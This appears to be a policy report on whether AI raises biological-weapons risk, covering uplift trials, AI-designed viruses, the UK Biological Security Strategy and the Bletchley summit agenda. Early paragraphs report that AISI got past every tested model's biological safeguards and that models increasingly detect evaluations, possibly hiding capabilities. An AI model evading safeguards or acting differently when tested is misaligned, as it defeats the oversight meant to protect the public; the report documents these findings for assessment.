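AI companies have mostly tested people on written plans, and the results for experts are more worrying than those for novices. In 2025, Anthropic found that novices with a model wrote somewhat better attack plans, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year, in tests of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates who used the model did about twice as well on a written virology task as those who had only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview involving 33 biologists, average scores were 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, but none of the plans was fully workable.

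Google and Anthropic have also asked specialists to try to get dangerous help from their models. According to Transformer, the models generally sped up the experts' research but confused novices by agreeing with them too readily, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement.

AI companies have expressed more concern in their public statements. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with strong safeguards but said it was "not sure" how test results translated into real-world uplift. These statements are weaker evidence than the trials because companies have commercial reasons to play down dangers and perhaps also to advertise their products' capabilities. Models also increasingly seem to detect when someone is testing them, so their answers may not show everything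 they can do.

An attacker using an ordinary account would first have to get past the model's safeguards. AISI has done this with every system it has tested, but it is getting harder. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Safeguards on openly released models are much easier to get past.

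### The AI-designed viruses of September 2025

All of these studies concern language models. The clearest result for specialised tools came in September 2025, when scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested roughly 300 designs, 16 of which produced working viruses. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics.

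A model had generated a whole genome, in which many genes have to work together. About one in 20 designs worked, which is a useful rate for a laboratory that can test hundreds of them. People concerned about state programmes and expert groups have reason to take this seriously.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about novices. The team were specialists who started from a small, very well-understood virus and chose which designs to test. They had also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the model's training data. The experiment did not address the different and harder problem of making a human virus more dangerous.

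In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that leaving dangerous data out of training worked well for openly available protein models while preserving most of their useful knowledge, though further training might undo the safeguard. On the same day, AISI published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild a biological tool from a published description. If they can do so reliably, keeping the original tool behind a login will offer less protection.

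### Why both sides can cite the same numbers

Suppose making and using a weapon takes five independent steps, and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of success at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If AI raises the chance of success to 90 per cent at two of the steps, perhaps understanding the science and planning the work, and leaves the other three unchanged, the overall chance becomes 0.9² × 0.3³, or about 2.2 per cent.

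Those who fear AI can correctly say that it has made success nine times as likely, but the attacker still fails about 98 times in 100, as sceptics can point out. How seriously a government should take this increase depends on how many people attempt an attack.

| Independent attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 20% |
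| 100 | 22% | 89% |

Jefferson and colleagues counted only three confirmed terrorist attempts up to 2014, which puts the historical record much closer to the top of this table than the bottom. But AI could also increase the number of attempts, as Sandbrink suggested, by making biological weapons look easier to develop than they are.

The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because people who are good at one kind of laboratory work are usually better at the others. Suppose a quarter of attackers are skilled and have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, while the rest have a 10 per cent chance. The average at each step is still 30 per cent, but the average chance of completing all five is now nearly 15 per cent, about 60 times higher than before, with almost all of that coming from the skilled group.

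If AI raises the success rate on the same two steps to 90 per cent for everybody, that 15 per cent hardly changes, because skilled people could already do those steps and unskilled people still fail at the other three. In this version, better information makes little difference, as the sceptics say, but the danger from people who already have the skills was much larger to begin with. AI would matter much more if it helped with the hands-on steps, or helped a specialist in one field do work in another.

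The laboratory trial offers weak evidence about which version is more realistic. If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated only about a 1.3-fold increase for the three core tasks. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that gains from separate tests should not be multiplied as if the steps were independent.

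### The 2026 international report and the MI5 warning

Official assessments have not settled the disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the AI-designed viruses and treats the virology result as a sign that AI now offers some of the practical advice that used to require years in a laboratory. It expresses uncertainty about the remaining practical obstacles, but it came out in early February 2026, about two weeks before the laboratory trial, which is the best evidence on the subject. The trial would probably have slightly reduced the experts' concern about novices, without giving them much evidence about anyone else.

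In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists AI alongside hostile states among the threats he described. EconoTimes reports that McCallum also said the outcome he feared had not yet happened.

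It is reasonable to give the warning some weight, because MI5 can see intelligence on plots and suspects that academics cannot. But McCallum was talking about what AI could do, and the published reports of his speech mention no plot in which AI had helped somebody make a biological weapon. MI5's view is also not wholly independent of the tests, because the AI Threat Assessment Centre it set up this year draws on expertise from AISI and other agencies. The extremism specialist Farah Pandith welcomes the centre in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026). The centre could be useful here because, unlike AISI or an academic trial, it can compare what models can do with what people under investigation are trying to do.

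### Results that would change people's minds

The most useful next study would be a larger laboratory trial with partly trained people and current models, including agents. Biology graduates with a year or two of laboratory work would be a good choice, partly because the trial could need fewer participants than one with novices. If only 5 per cent of novices finish without AI, researchers need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 10 per cent. If 30 per cent of graduates finish without AI, about 160 in each group would give the same chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent.

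If that trial showed a clear gain, especially on the hands-on tasks, sceptics would find it hard to explain away. They could no longer say that AI helps only with information, and their claim that hands-on work is still the hard part would apply only to novices. They could still argue that few people like the trial's participants want to cause mass death, which no laboratory trial can test.

If the graduates did no better with AI, and the trial was large enough to rule out a moderate benefit, Moulange's argument would lose much of its support. The companies' results with experts would then look like evidence that AI improves written plans but not the work that follows. The participants would need proper training in using the models, or critics would blame the result on bad prompts.

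Some smaller results would help too. AISI could publish its laboratory success rates alongside those of a comparison group, and repeat the plasmid test on this year's models. Sceptics would lose one of their more specific examples if the models could reliably produce a complete design, though another year of failure would strengthen it. Researchers could also study planning and logistics, which most tests leave out. VERTIC's Hailey Wingo, who co-wrote the 2024 article criticising hype about AI, told Transformer that help with carrying out an attack might be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon. Such studies would need strict controls on publication.

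A single trial will always be slightly out of date. Participants in the Boston trial finished in August 2025, and companies had released better models by the time the results came out the following February. Active Site wants trials to be repeated regularly. If researchers kept the tasks the same each year, a steady rise in the number of people who complete them would be informative even if no single trial was large enough to prove much.

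## How far outside advisers shaped the UK Biological Security Strategy

Outside groups probably had a modest influence on the text of Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy and a clearer influence on what the government did afterwards. They got much of what they wanted on leadership and access to experts, but COVID-19 had already pushed officials in the same direction. Their known requests from before June 2023 barely mention AI, and the strategy contains little about it.

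### How the government rewrote the strategy

The UK government published its first Biological Security Strategy in 2018. In March 2021, a year into the pandemic, it called for a new one in its Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy. On 16 February 2022 it invited health and security experts to submit evidence within about six weeks (UK government, 2022).

In the UK government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022), officials asked broad questions about current threats, threats in five and ten years, the lessons of COVID-19, and how to measure progress. None of the questions mentioned AI. Officials also asked whether Britain should have "a single accountable role or body" for biological threats, so they were considering central leadership before any submissions arrived.

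The UK government received 118 responses, 46 per cent of them from academia and 19 per cent from industry. The Royal Society of Biology (2022), which represents biologists and learned societies, responded. Cambridge researchers sent at least two submissions, the CSER-led document and *Submission of Evidence for the Biological Security Strategy Call for Evidence* (Rios Rojas, Petrovan and Sutherland, 2022). Petrovan and Sutherland signed both.

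An EA Forum post, *Impact opportunity influence UK biological security strategy*, urged readers who had thought about biological risks to respond, because it "could be high impact". The published breakdown sorts responses by sector, so it does not show how many people took this advice.

Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) say in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* that they also joined a series of roundtable discussions with the Cabinet Office team working on the strategy. The six authors came from CLTR, CSER and IBBIS.

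The government published the strategy on 12 June 2023. It set 15 outcomes for 2030 and named the department, agency or joint unit responsible for each. Most of the outcomes, such as a "Biothreats Radar" to give ministers real-time information on outbreaks, concern natural disease or apply to every kind of threat. Only one deals solely with preventing biological weapons. Another, on "responsible innovation", contains most of the strategy's material on the misuse of new technology.

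In its press release launching the strategy, the UK government advertised "unprecedented investment" and said it was "now" spending more than £1.5 billion a year on biosecurity (*Dowden*, 2023). The word "now" suggests that much of the money was already in departmental budgets. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether any of it was new.

The strategy estimates that COVID-19 will cost the British state £376 billion in total. Counting only that cost, spending £1.5 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of an equally expensive pandemic by 0.4 percentage points. This is a good argument for preparing for outbreaks in general, but it does not help a minister decide how much to spend on AI.

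### What the strategy contains about AI

The 2023 strategy treats AI mainly as an opportunity. The UK government wrote that AI was helping with drug discovery, gene editing and medical imaging, and listed it among the skills that British biosecurity would need. Only one of the 141 numbered paragraphs directly links AI to a danger. In it, the government warns that combining biology with robotics, machine learning and AI creates "cyberbiosecurity risk", roughly the risk that somebody could attack or misuse the computer systems that modern biology relies on.

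The strategy's longest passage on AI is a case study of AlphaFold, software that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developer, the London company DeepMind, consulted more than 30 experts, some of them in biosecurity, before releasing it openly. That was a sensible precaution, but DeepMind took it voluntarily, and the government did not ask other developers in the strategy to do the same.

The strategy's main text does not mention chatbots, the help they might give an attacker, or safeguards for AI-enabled biological tools. ChatGPT had been public for more than six months when the strategy was published, but the call for evidence had closed long before ChatGPT appeared. Sandbrink's paper distinguishing chatbots from design tools came out in the same month as the strategy. Officials would have had to add the subject late and largely on their own initiative.

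The UK Biological Security Strategy said that advances in science brought "new, potentially extreme risks", and that DNA synthesis could help somebody build a new pathogen. The proposed response was tentative. The government would work with industry and academia on a proportionate approach, which "could include" incentives for companies to screen DNA orders and customers.

### What the groups asked for and what they got

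The table compares earlier requests with the final text. "Partly adopted" means that the government accepted the general idea but left out something important.

| Request | Who asked | What the government promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear central leadership | CLTR | A lead minister, a senior official in overall charge and a named lead for each outcome | Adopted |
| Outside audit of how government manages these risks | CLTR | An external advisory board, convened by chief scientific advisers | Partly adopted |
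| A standing forum for outside experts | Members of the three groups, in 2019 | The UK Biosecurity Leadership Council | Adopted |
| A detailed implementation plan | CLTR | Lists of short-, medium- and long-term commitments, without targets for every outcome | Partly adopted |
| A national coordinating body | CSER and CLTR | A coordination unit inside the Cabinet Office, but no separate centre | Partly adopted |
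| A larger role for academics and civil society | CSER | Regular consultation of academics and companies, with little about civil society | Partly adopted |
| Better biosecurity and ethics education for scientists | CSER | Updated guidance and codes of conduct, but no teaching programme | Partly adopted |
| Attention to climate and the environment | CSER | A "climate focused approach" covering people, animals, plants and the environment | Adopted |
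| A part for amateur biologists in making policy | CSER | Nothing | Absent |

Three of the nine requests succeeded fully, five succeeded in part and one failed. This count probably overstates the groups' success, because the first four rows come from the 2023 response, in which Rose and colleagues picked out commitments that matched their own earlier recommendations. They had little reason to include requests that ministers ignored.

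The last five rows are a fairer test of the advisers' influence, because Hobson and colleagues put those requests in writing more than a year before the strategy was published. The government fully adopted only the least specific of the five.

Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, Rose and colleagues called the advisory board an "external audit function", but the senior official in charge of the strategy appoints the scientific advisers who convene the board, and the board advises that same official. The board can challenge a policy, but an auditor would normally be more independent of the people being audited.

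*Future Proof* and the Cambridge researchers called for a national coordinating centre. The government later announced a "Network of National Biosecurity Centres", but despite the similar name, this is a group of large government laboratories, including those at Weybridge and Porton Down. It may be very useful, but it is not an institution for bringing outsiders into policy.

### Was it the groups or the pandemic?

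A match between a request and a promise does not show that one caused the other. Almost every adopted item has another plausible source.

COVID-19 is the most obvious influence on the strategy. Its plans for monitoring disease build on measures improvised during the pandemic, when officials tested sewage from more than 300 treatment works and universities helped sequence the virus on a large scale. In setting out its programme of regular exercises, the government cited a 2021 report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, on how badly prepared the country had been.

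Officials also had their own plans. They had set up interim arrangements for overseeing biosecurity while they drafted the strategy, and the new leadership structure made these permanent. The 2018 version already included the idea of treating human, animal and plant health together, so the Cambridge researchers may have contributed little to their one clear success. Government scientists and several expert committees were advising ministers throughout.

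It is hard even to say whose idea a recommendation was. Nelson (2019) describes a four-hour workshop where participants developed a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, cutting 46 ideas to eight and then to four. The same people met at other workshops, sat on other panels and wrote for one another's reports, so Cabinet Office officials could have heard the same idea from several sources.

There is better evidence that the groups had access. The launch press release quoted Cassidy Nelson of CLTR alongside the Deputy Prime Minister, the government's chief scientific adviser and the head of the UK Health Security Agency. Nelson was the only one from outside government. The strategy also named IBBIS, then very new, alongside the Wellcome Trust and the OECD as organizations that would be "increasingly influential" in promoting good standards.

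This shows that officials knew the groups and valued their support, but not that officials changed the text because of them, since a press office normally collects friendly comments after the text is finished. Nelson commented favourably but also called for "sustained resourcing".

The groups most likely made it easier for officials to do what they were already inclined to do, and supplied some of the details. Drafts of the strategy or minutes of the roundtables could show whether the groups did more.

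### What the joint response welcomed and what it found missing

Rose and colleagues published their response within days. They welcomed the new leadership structure, the plans for surveillance that could detect unfamiliar pathogens, the Leadership Council and the ambition to lead other countries on responsible innovation. They had five main complaints or requests:

- **Money.** They wanted funding to continue at a level that matched the risk.
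- **Milestones.** They asked for measurable targets for each outcome by September 2023. They pointed out that the Cabinet Office had already published specific milestones for its plan to produce vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days of a new threat.
- **Regulation.** The government wanted to be a world leader in responsible innovation but had given little detail about the rules at home. They suggested a formal commitment to consider regulating DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines.
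- **Expertise.** They wanted a clearer way of finding advisers, including social scientists and specialists in risk management and misinformation.
- **Other defences.** They thought the government should study measures besides drugs and vaccines, which may not be available for some time after an outbreak begins.

AI appears only once, in brackets, as an example of how quickly technology was changing. If these groups had been pressing ministers hard about AI and biological weapons, this would have been a natural place to complain that the strategy had neglected the subject. Their attention seems to have shifted to AI later in 2023. Sophie Rose told the Lords in April 2024 that most of the CLTR team's work over the previous year had been on either DNA screening or the overlap between AI and biology.

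### The Leadership Council

The UK Biosecurity Leadership Council gave the groups a more regular way to influence policy. The science ministry set it up in 2023, with the science minister as chair. The UK government's *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council (closed)* lists 19 other members. Four came from organizations described earlier: Nelson of CLTR, Lalitha Sundaram of CSER, Piers Millett of IBBIS and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London. Nine came from companies or their trade association, including AstraZeneca, GSK and Google DeepMind. The Lords committee understood Rose to be a member, but Rose is not on the list.

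Four of the 19 seats is a large share for such a small field, but far too few to give it control. The four also disagree about a lot. Lentzos, for example, is sceptical about AI. Companies had more than twice as many seats, which may help explain the government's preference for voluntary measures.

Millett told the Science and Technology Committee that an underrated benefit of the council was giving scientists somebody to talk to. Before it existed, a researcher worried about a colleague could contact an anonymous police tip line, but the threshold for using it was high. Most such worries are vaguer, for example that someone in another laboratory has been asking odd questions. A council member known to both scientists and officials could pass on such concerns informally.

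The council is also the best documented case of outside influence. In the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), officials wrote that the science ministry had published its voluntary screening guidance on the council's recommendation. The ministry had published the guidance by October 2024. CLTR had run a screening workshop for the ministry in October 2023, and both CLTR and IBBIS had people on the council.

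Even here, the groups were only part of the cause. The United States published its own screening framework the day before the Lords hearing, and Millett warned that Britain would have to adopt American standards or risk developing incompatible ones. The result was also weaker than the compulsory screening that both witnesses had recommended to the Lords.

In January 2025 the government renamed the council the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. The new name emphasizes innovation instead of security, though the panel's work seems to have changed less than its name. By July 2025 the panel had met six times, and its discussions had helped the ministry choose five priorities, including screening and the combination of biology with AI and automation. A second group of experts joined during the following year.

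Millett told the Lords that the officials who supported the council would probably stay in place "unless there is a major restructuring". Ministers have since broken up the science ministry, so the panel may now have to rebuild some of those relationships.

### What two witnesses asked the Lords for

The hearing on 30 April 2024 came ten months after the strategy, so it cannot have influenced the text. It is still useful for assessing what happened next, because Lord Lucas asked both witnesses for their top three recommendations to the next government, and the transcript records their answers.

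Rose called the strategy "an immense improvement" on the previous version, and Millett praised the Cabinet Office's central role, which brought in departments that might otherwise have left the subject to the Ministry of Defence. But they were still asking for the milestones they had wanted by September 2023. Millett suggested deadlines of about six months, like the 180-day limits in an American executive order on AI.

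Millett also gave an example of how fragile such plans can be. Britain's funding for work with foreign scientists to prevent weapons development had "basically disappeared" between the two strategies. The government had since restored it, but could easily cut it again in a later budget.

The table shows what had happened to their recommendations by July 2026.

| Recommendation in April 2024 | Position by July 2026 |
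|---|---|
| Build the government's ability to assess new risks, including from AI (Rose) | A permanent team tests AI models for chemical and biological risks |
| Publish guidance on good DNA screening (Rose) | Published in 2024 |
| Improve oversight of dual-use research (Rose) | The main public research funder updated its statement on research that others could misuse |
| Require screening, and require scientists to use companies that screen (Millett) | Still under consideration |
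| Develop a more detailed international standard for screening (Millett) | Does not feature in the delivery reports |
| Extend export controls to biological parts and databases of dangerous sequences (Millett) | Britain gave partner countries a paper on AI risks and planned to support further controls |

The government acted most readily on measures that placed no new duties on anyone. It could set up a testing team and publish guidance without a new law. Both measures were already under way or under discussion before the hearing, so the witnesses may have encouraged ministers rather than changed their minds.

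Rose thought that understanding of AI's risks was still "too premature" for anything resembling regulation, and wanted officials to test models repeatedly so that they would be ready to act if the danger grew. The government took a similar approach.

### How AI entered the delivery reports

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 adopted the 2023 strategy. In a statement to Parliament on 24 October 2024, the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden listed the strategy's achievements so far, including a new permanent capability for "sensitive testing of biological risks in AI models" (McFadden, 2024). The strategy had not promised this capability. It belonged to the AI Safety Institute, which the previous government created after publishing the strategy, and ministers later counted the institute's work as part of the strategy's delivery.

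The July 2025 report also said that Britain had worked with AI companies to reduce risks and help them develop their own danger thresholds. It described a network of ten laboratories that would try to tell whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or intentional. Officials hoped the network would deter attackers by making them less sure of escaping blame.

The same report partly met the demand for milestones. Officials had created a framework for measuring progress and reviewed all biosecurity spending across government. But the framework was internal, so outsiders could not use it to check whether ministers were keeping their promises.

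By July 2026 AI had become one of the main subjects. The UK government warned that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory robots were giving more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research. It also raised less familiar dangers, such as deliberately corrupting the biological data that scientists use to train AI models, and tampering with automated laboratories.

The "Prevent" section of the 2026 report covers four outcomes. Two deal mainly with natural disease and border checks, and the other two contain most of the measures on AI and deliberate threats.

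The outcome on responsible innovation covers AI the most. Over the previous year, the government had surveyed people about the screening guidance, helped the OECD draft international recommendations on synthetic biology and held technical talks with the EU. It also published guidance for organizations that hold large amounts of British genetic data. For the next 12 months, it promised another AI Security Institute report on the most advanced models, as well as the decision on compulsory screening and the work on options for an AI law.

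The promises on screening and legislation are less firm than they look. In 2025 the government had already said it would make the screening guidance statutory within the year "if deemed necessary and appropriate", but a year later it still had not decided whether this was necessary. On AI, ministers promised only to look at options and, without setting a deadline, to legislate "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

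The outcome on preventing weapons mostly concerns states and terrorists. Britain had spent more than £5 million on projects in 52 countries to reduce biological threats. A longer programme in Africa, run with three other countries, helped three states join the BWC and helped 18 with their laws. Britain also proposed a G7 working group on biological weapons and presented papers on AI risks and disease monitoring to the Australia Group. Britain and four European allies concluded that Russia had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a toxin, and took the evidence to the chemical and biological weapons treaty bodies.

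The Navalny case supports the sceptics' view that governments are more likely to use such weapons for assassination than for mass killing. Nothing in the report suggests that AI was involved. Some of the more immediate risks have little to do with advanced technology. For example, ministers planned to examine how easily people could obtain the raw materials for some toxins, as an inquiry into the Southport attack had recommended.

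Elsewhere in the report, the government announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, including the use of AI to improve biosecurity. Progress is also easier to follow in the 2026 report than in the 2023 strategy, because the report lists under each outcome what officials did and what they plan to do next. Yet it calls most of the plans "ambitions", and the government itself judged that it was on track to meet all its medium-term commitments by 2028. Rose told the Lords in 2024 that the CLTR team was making its own assessment of all 15 outcomes. Regular assessments of that kind would be more useful to Parliament than another list of achievements.

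### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organization that will use advanced AI to defend against disease. It will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It will work with the government's public-health, animal-health and defence laboratories, and with the medicines regulator on how to assess AI-designed drugs.

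The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, but the announcement describes their contributions as services rather than cash:

- OpenAI will give £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support.

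Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for biology, will also take part in research or share their tools. The government hopes to attract philanthropic money later.

The headline figure of £300 million is therefore hard to interpret. A credit is valued at the price the company charges for its model, which may be much more than the model costs to run. Its value to a lab also depends on whether the lab needs that model. The £100 million of public money or other donors will have to pay for laboratory equipment, biological samples and most salaries. The announcement does not include the number of years that any of these sums must cover.

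There is still a good case for the arrangement. The government cannot build equally capable models itself, and heavy use at the normal price would be expensive. Companies whose products may increase a risk can reasonably be expected to help pay for protection against it. Scientists working on defence would also get the kind of managed access to advanced models that Moulange wanted.

The work should be useful even if AI turns out to give attackers little help, because earlier detection and faster vaccines also protect people from natural outbreaks. The UK Health Security Agency already has AI tools that examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and predict which strains of bird flu might spread to people.

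The lab could become dependent on companies whose interests it may need to oppose. If its scientists found that one supplier's model was unusually helpful to attackers, or that a cheap method without AI detected outbreaks just as well, publishing the result could embarrass a company that provides a large part of the lab's resources. The scientists could feel some pressure even if nobody threatened them. Researchers who build their methods around one company's model may also struggle to switch to another when the credits run out.

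This matters less than it would for a regulator. The lab will not decide whether a model is safe to release, and the AI Security Institute, a separate body, will continue to test the companies' models. But the lab's research is meant to cover risks that AI itself makes possible, so the separation is not complete. Both bodies also want early access to the best models from the same few companies, so they may both need favours from them.

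The government has promised a scientific advisory committee but has not yet named its members. It could reduce the concern by publishing the agreements with the companies, giving the lab an explicit right to publish results the companies dislike, and keeping people with financial ties to the suppliers out of decisions about which models to use. The lab could also spend some of its public money on open models so that it always has an alternative.

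It is unclear whether any outside body had proposed a lab like this, and the Cabinet Office does not credit one. The nearest earlier ideas differ from it in important ways. Nelson and Lewis's 2020 plan for a national institute hardly covered AI, and *Future Proof* and the Cambridge researchers mainly called for a body to coordinate policy. The lab's first two tasks do not include the safeguards for biological tools that CLTR called for in 2024.

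Moulange's January 2026 ideas came closest to the lab, which provides some of what he wanted on defensive technology, company funding and access to models. His later secondment to the government may have let him argue for these ideas from inside, but the announcement gives no sign of who first suggested combining them in a new organization.

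## How biological misuse became a leading topic at the Bletchley Park summit

In June 2023 the British government published a Biological Security Strategy that barely mentioned AI. Less than five months later, biological misuse was among the first risks that delegates discussed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The published record suggests that Downing Street, security officials and AI researchers did more to put it on the agenda than the biosecurity groups. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) attended, but there is no public evidence that it chose the topic.

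### How the agenda took shape

The New York Times's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the AI Safety Institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of progress surprised even them and would affect government, jobs and national security. The published account of the meeting does not mention biology.

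On 4 September the UK government published five aims for the summit. These were general aims, such as a shared understanding of the risks and more collaboration on research. But the government gave only one example of a dangerous capability, which was wider access to information that could undermine biosecurity.

Later that month the organizers explained in a public introduction, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that they had chosen to focus on two kinds of risk: misuse, for example in biological or cyber-attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. A press release on 25 October, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, went further and referred to non-state actors using AI "to design bioweapons". Designing a weapon is a much more serious capability than finding information, and the government's discussion paper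 did not show that chatbots could design one.

### A cautious paper and a bolder speech

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* has a short section on "Dual Use Science risks". Officials wrote that chatbots could give tailored scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions, and had some ability to troubleshoot experiments. They also expected general models to make specialised biological tools easier to use, as AI agents now do.

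They described the effect of current systems on biological and chemical security as "still limited", and noted that experts disagreed and that novel laboratory work remained difficult. They also acknowledged that nobody knew whether chatbots offered anything beyond a web search, because no study had yet compared the two.

The evidence was thin. Six of the section's 16 footnotes cite the same NTI report, which readers could not check because it had not yet been published. Another cites the student exercise that had no comparison group.

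The next day, Sunak (2023) was more direct in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, listing chemical and biological weapons first among the dangers, ahead of terrorism, cybercrime and loss of control. He argued that companies should not be the ones to judge whether their own systems are safe, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate.

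Concern about biological weapons supported a policy of state testing of AI without new laws. A university can test a chatbot for bias, but thoroughly testing whether it can help with biological weapons may require secret knowledge.

### What the delegates agreed

François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, chaired the first roundtable on 1 November, which covered misuse in biology and cybersecurity. According to the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), GPT-4 and similar models already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including by designing biological or chemical weapons. The summary gives no evidence for this and is firmer than the discussion paper published a week earlier. The small RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 did not settle the question.

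The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to biological risk only in general terms. In it, 28 countries and the EU said they were "especially concerned" about risks in areas "such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm, but did not mention biological weapons or the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

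Officials had largely left specialised systems such as AlphaFold out of the discussion paper, but the declaration also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. That wording could include AI-enabled biological tools, though it places no duty on their developers.

### Who advised the organizers and who attended

The best-documented advisers came from AI research and national security. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new government research team, listed seven initial advisory board members, including the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. None of the seven came from the biosecurity or disarmament groups.

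Two other members, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, also reviewed the discussion paper. The government says the reviewers only commented on it, so they may not have agreed with all of it.

The Frontier AI Taskforce paid for some outside expertise on biology. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) describes two contracts from that October. Faculty, a British AI company, would study how far language models could help a novice "bad actor", and Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy, would study the models' potential to speed up the life sciences. By 30 October the Taskforce had 11 partners, including RAND but not CLTR, CSER or any of the disarmament institutes.

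Oxford and Cambridge had links to the Taskforce through computer science. Yarin Gal of Oxford became its research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan its research before the summit. Neither appointment is evidence that the universities' existential-risk centres influenced the agenda.

The UK government's official attendee list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names organizations but not people. It includes CLTR, the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and CLTR's funder, Open Philanthropy. It does not include CSER, the University of Cambridge, King's College London, UNIDIR, SIPRI, VERTIC or Spiez Laboratory. Someone from UNIDIR could have come with the United Nations, or someone from Spiez with the Swiss government, but the list doesn't show whether anyone did.

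Oddly, a summit so concerned with biological weapons apparently included few people who work on the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts on the treaty might have pointed out that its ban already covered weapons designed with AI.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says it also published a paper on AI and biological weapons on 18 October. It ran its DNA-screening workshop for the science ministry that month. By then, the government had already been using biosecurity as its example for six weeks. The discussion paper's footnotes cite a separate briefing, described by Longterm Wiki, that CLTR wrote with a centre at the Alan Turing Institute, but they cite it on societal harms.

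| Possible link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CLTR attended the summit | Documented | Official attendee list |
| Officials used Jonas Sandbrink's work on biological design tools | Documented | Footnote in the discussion paper |
| Officials used CLTR's work in the discussion paper | Documented, but not on biology | Footnotes on societal harms |
| Effective altruists influenced the agenda | Reported | Press and campaign-group investigations |
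| CLTR or former Oxford researchers put biology on the agenda | Inferred | Timing, shared ideas and contacts |

The footnote citing Sandbrink's paper is the clearest sign of the Oxford group's influence on the biology section. Sandbrink had published the paper in June, so officials could have used it without speaking to him.

### Why biology suited a summit

The government did not publish its reasons for giving biology so much prominence, but several are easy to infer. Ministers had just lived through COVID-19 and could see why a deliberate outbreak was worth worrying about without understanding how a language model works. Biological weapons are also easier to picture than loss of control, which officials themselves called a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

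Rival states could also agree on biological misuse. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already commits its members, including the United States and China, to oppose biological weapons, and a government gives up nothing by objecting to terrorists who want them. Disinformation or surveillance would have been a more awkward topic, because some of the governments attending might have been among the accused. After the summit, Sunak (2023) emphasized in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that both the United States and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

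The agreement was easier to reach because Russia and North Korea, the two countries that the US government later said had offensive biological weapons programmes, were not on the attendee list. The organizers had also framed misuse around non-state actors, so nobody had to discuss what states might do with AI.

Biological misuse also fitted Britain's existing security work. The country already had intelligence agencies, defence laboratories and a new strategy for biological threats. Its allies were moving in the same direction. In the week of the summit, an American executive order directed agencies that fund the life sciences to take steps against the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. ITPro Today reports that the British ambassador in Washington welcomed the order, although the two countries were signalling different priorities on AI.

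These reasons explain why the topic was convenient, but they don't show that it was the most important risk, and the danger could be real even if it was easy to agree on.

### Did the agenda crowd out present harms?

More than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak before the summit. According to nen.press, they called the summit a "missed opportunity" dominated by large technology companies, and spoke up for the workers and communities most affected by AI. Computer Weekly reported a similar complaint that the government was putting speculative risks ahead of harm AI was already causing.

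Others objected to the people involved. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, accused the Taskforce of conflicts of interest with technology companies and pointed to members who supported effective altruism, a movement many of whose members prioritize extreme risks. Byline Times (2023) published the same investigation, so the two are not independent sources. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* mentions a Politico article that also accused effective altruists of steering British policy.

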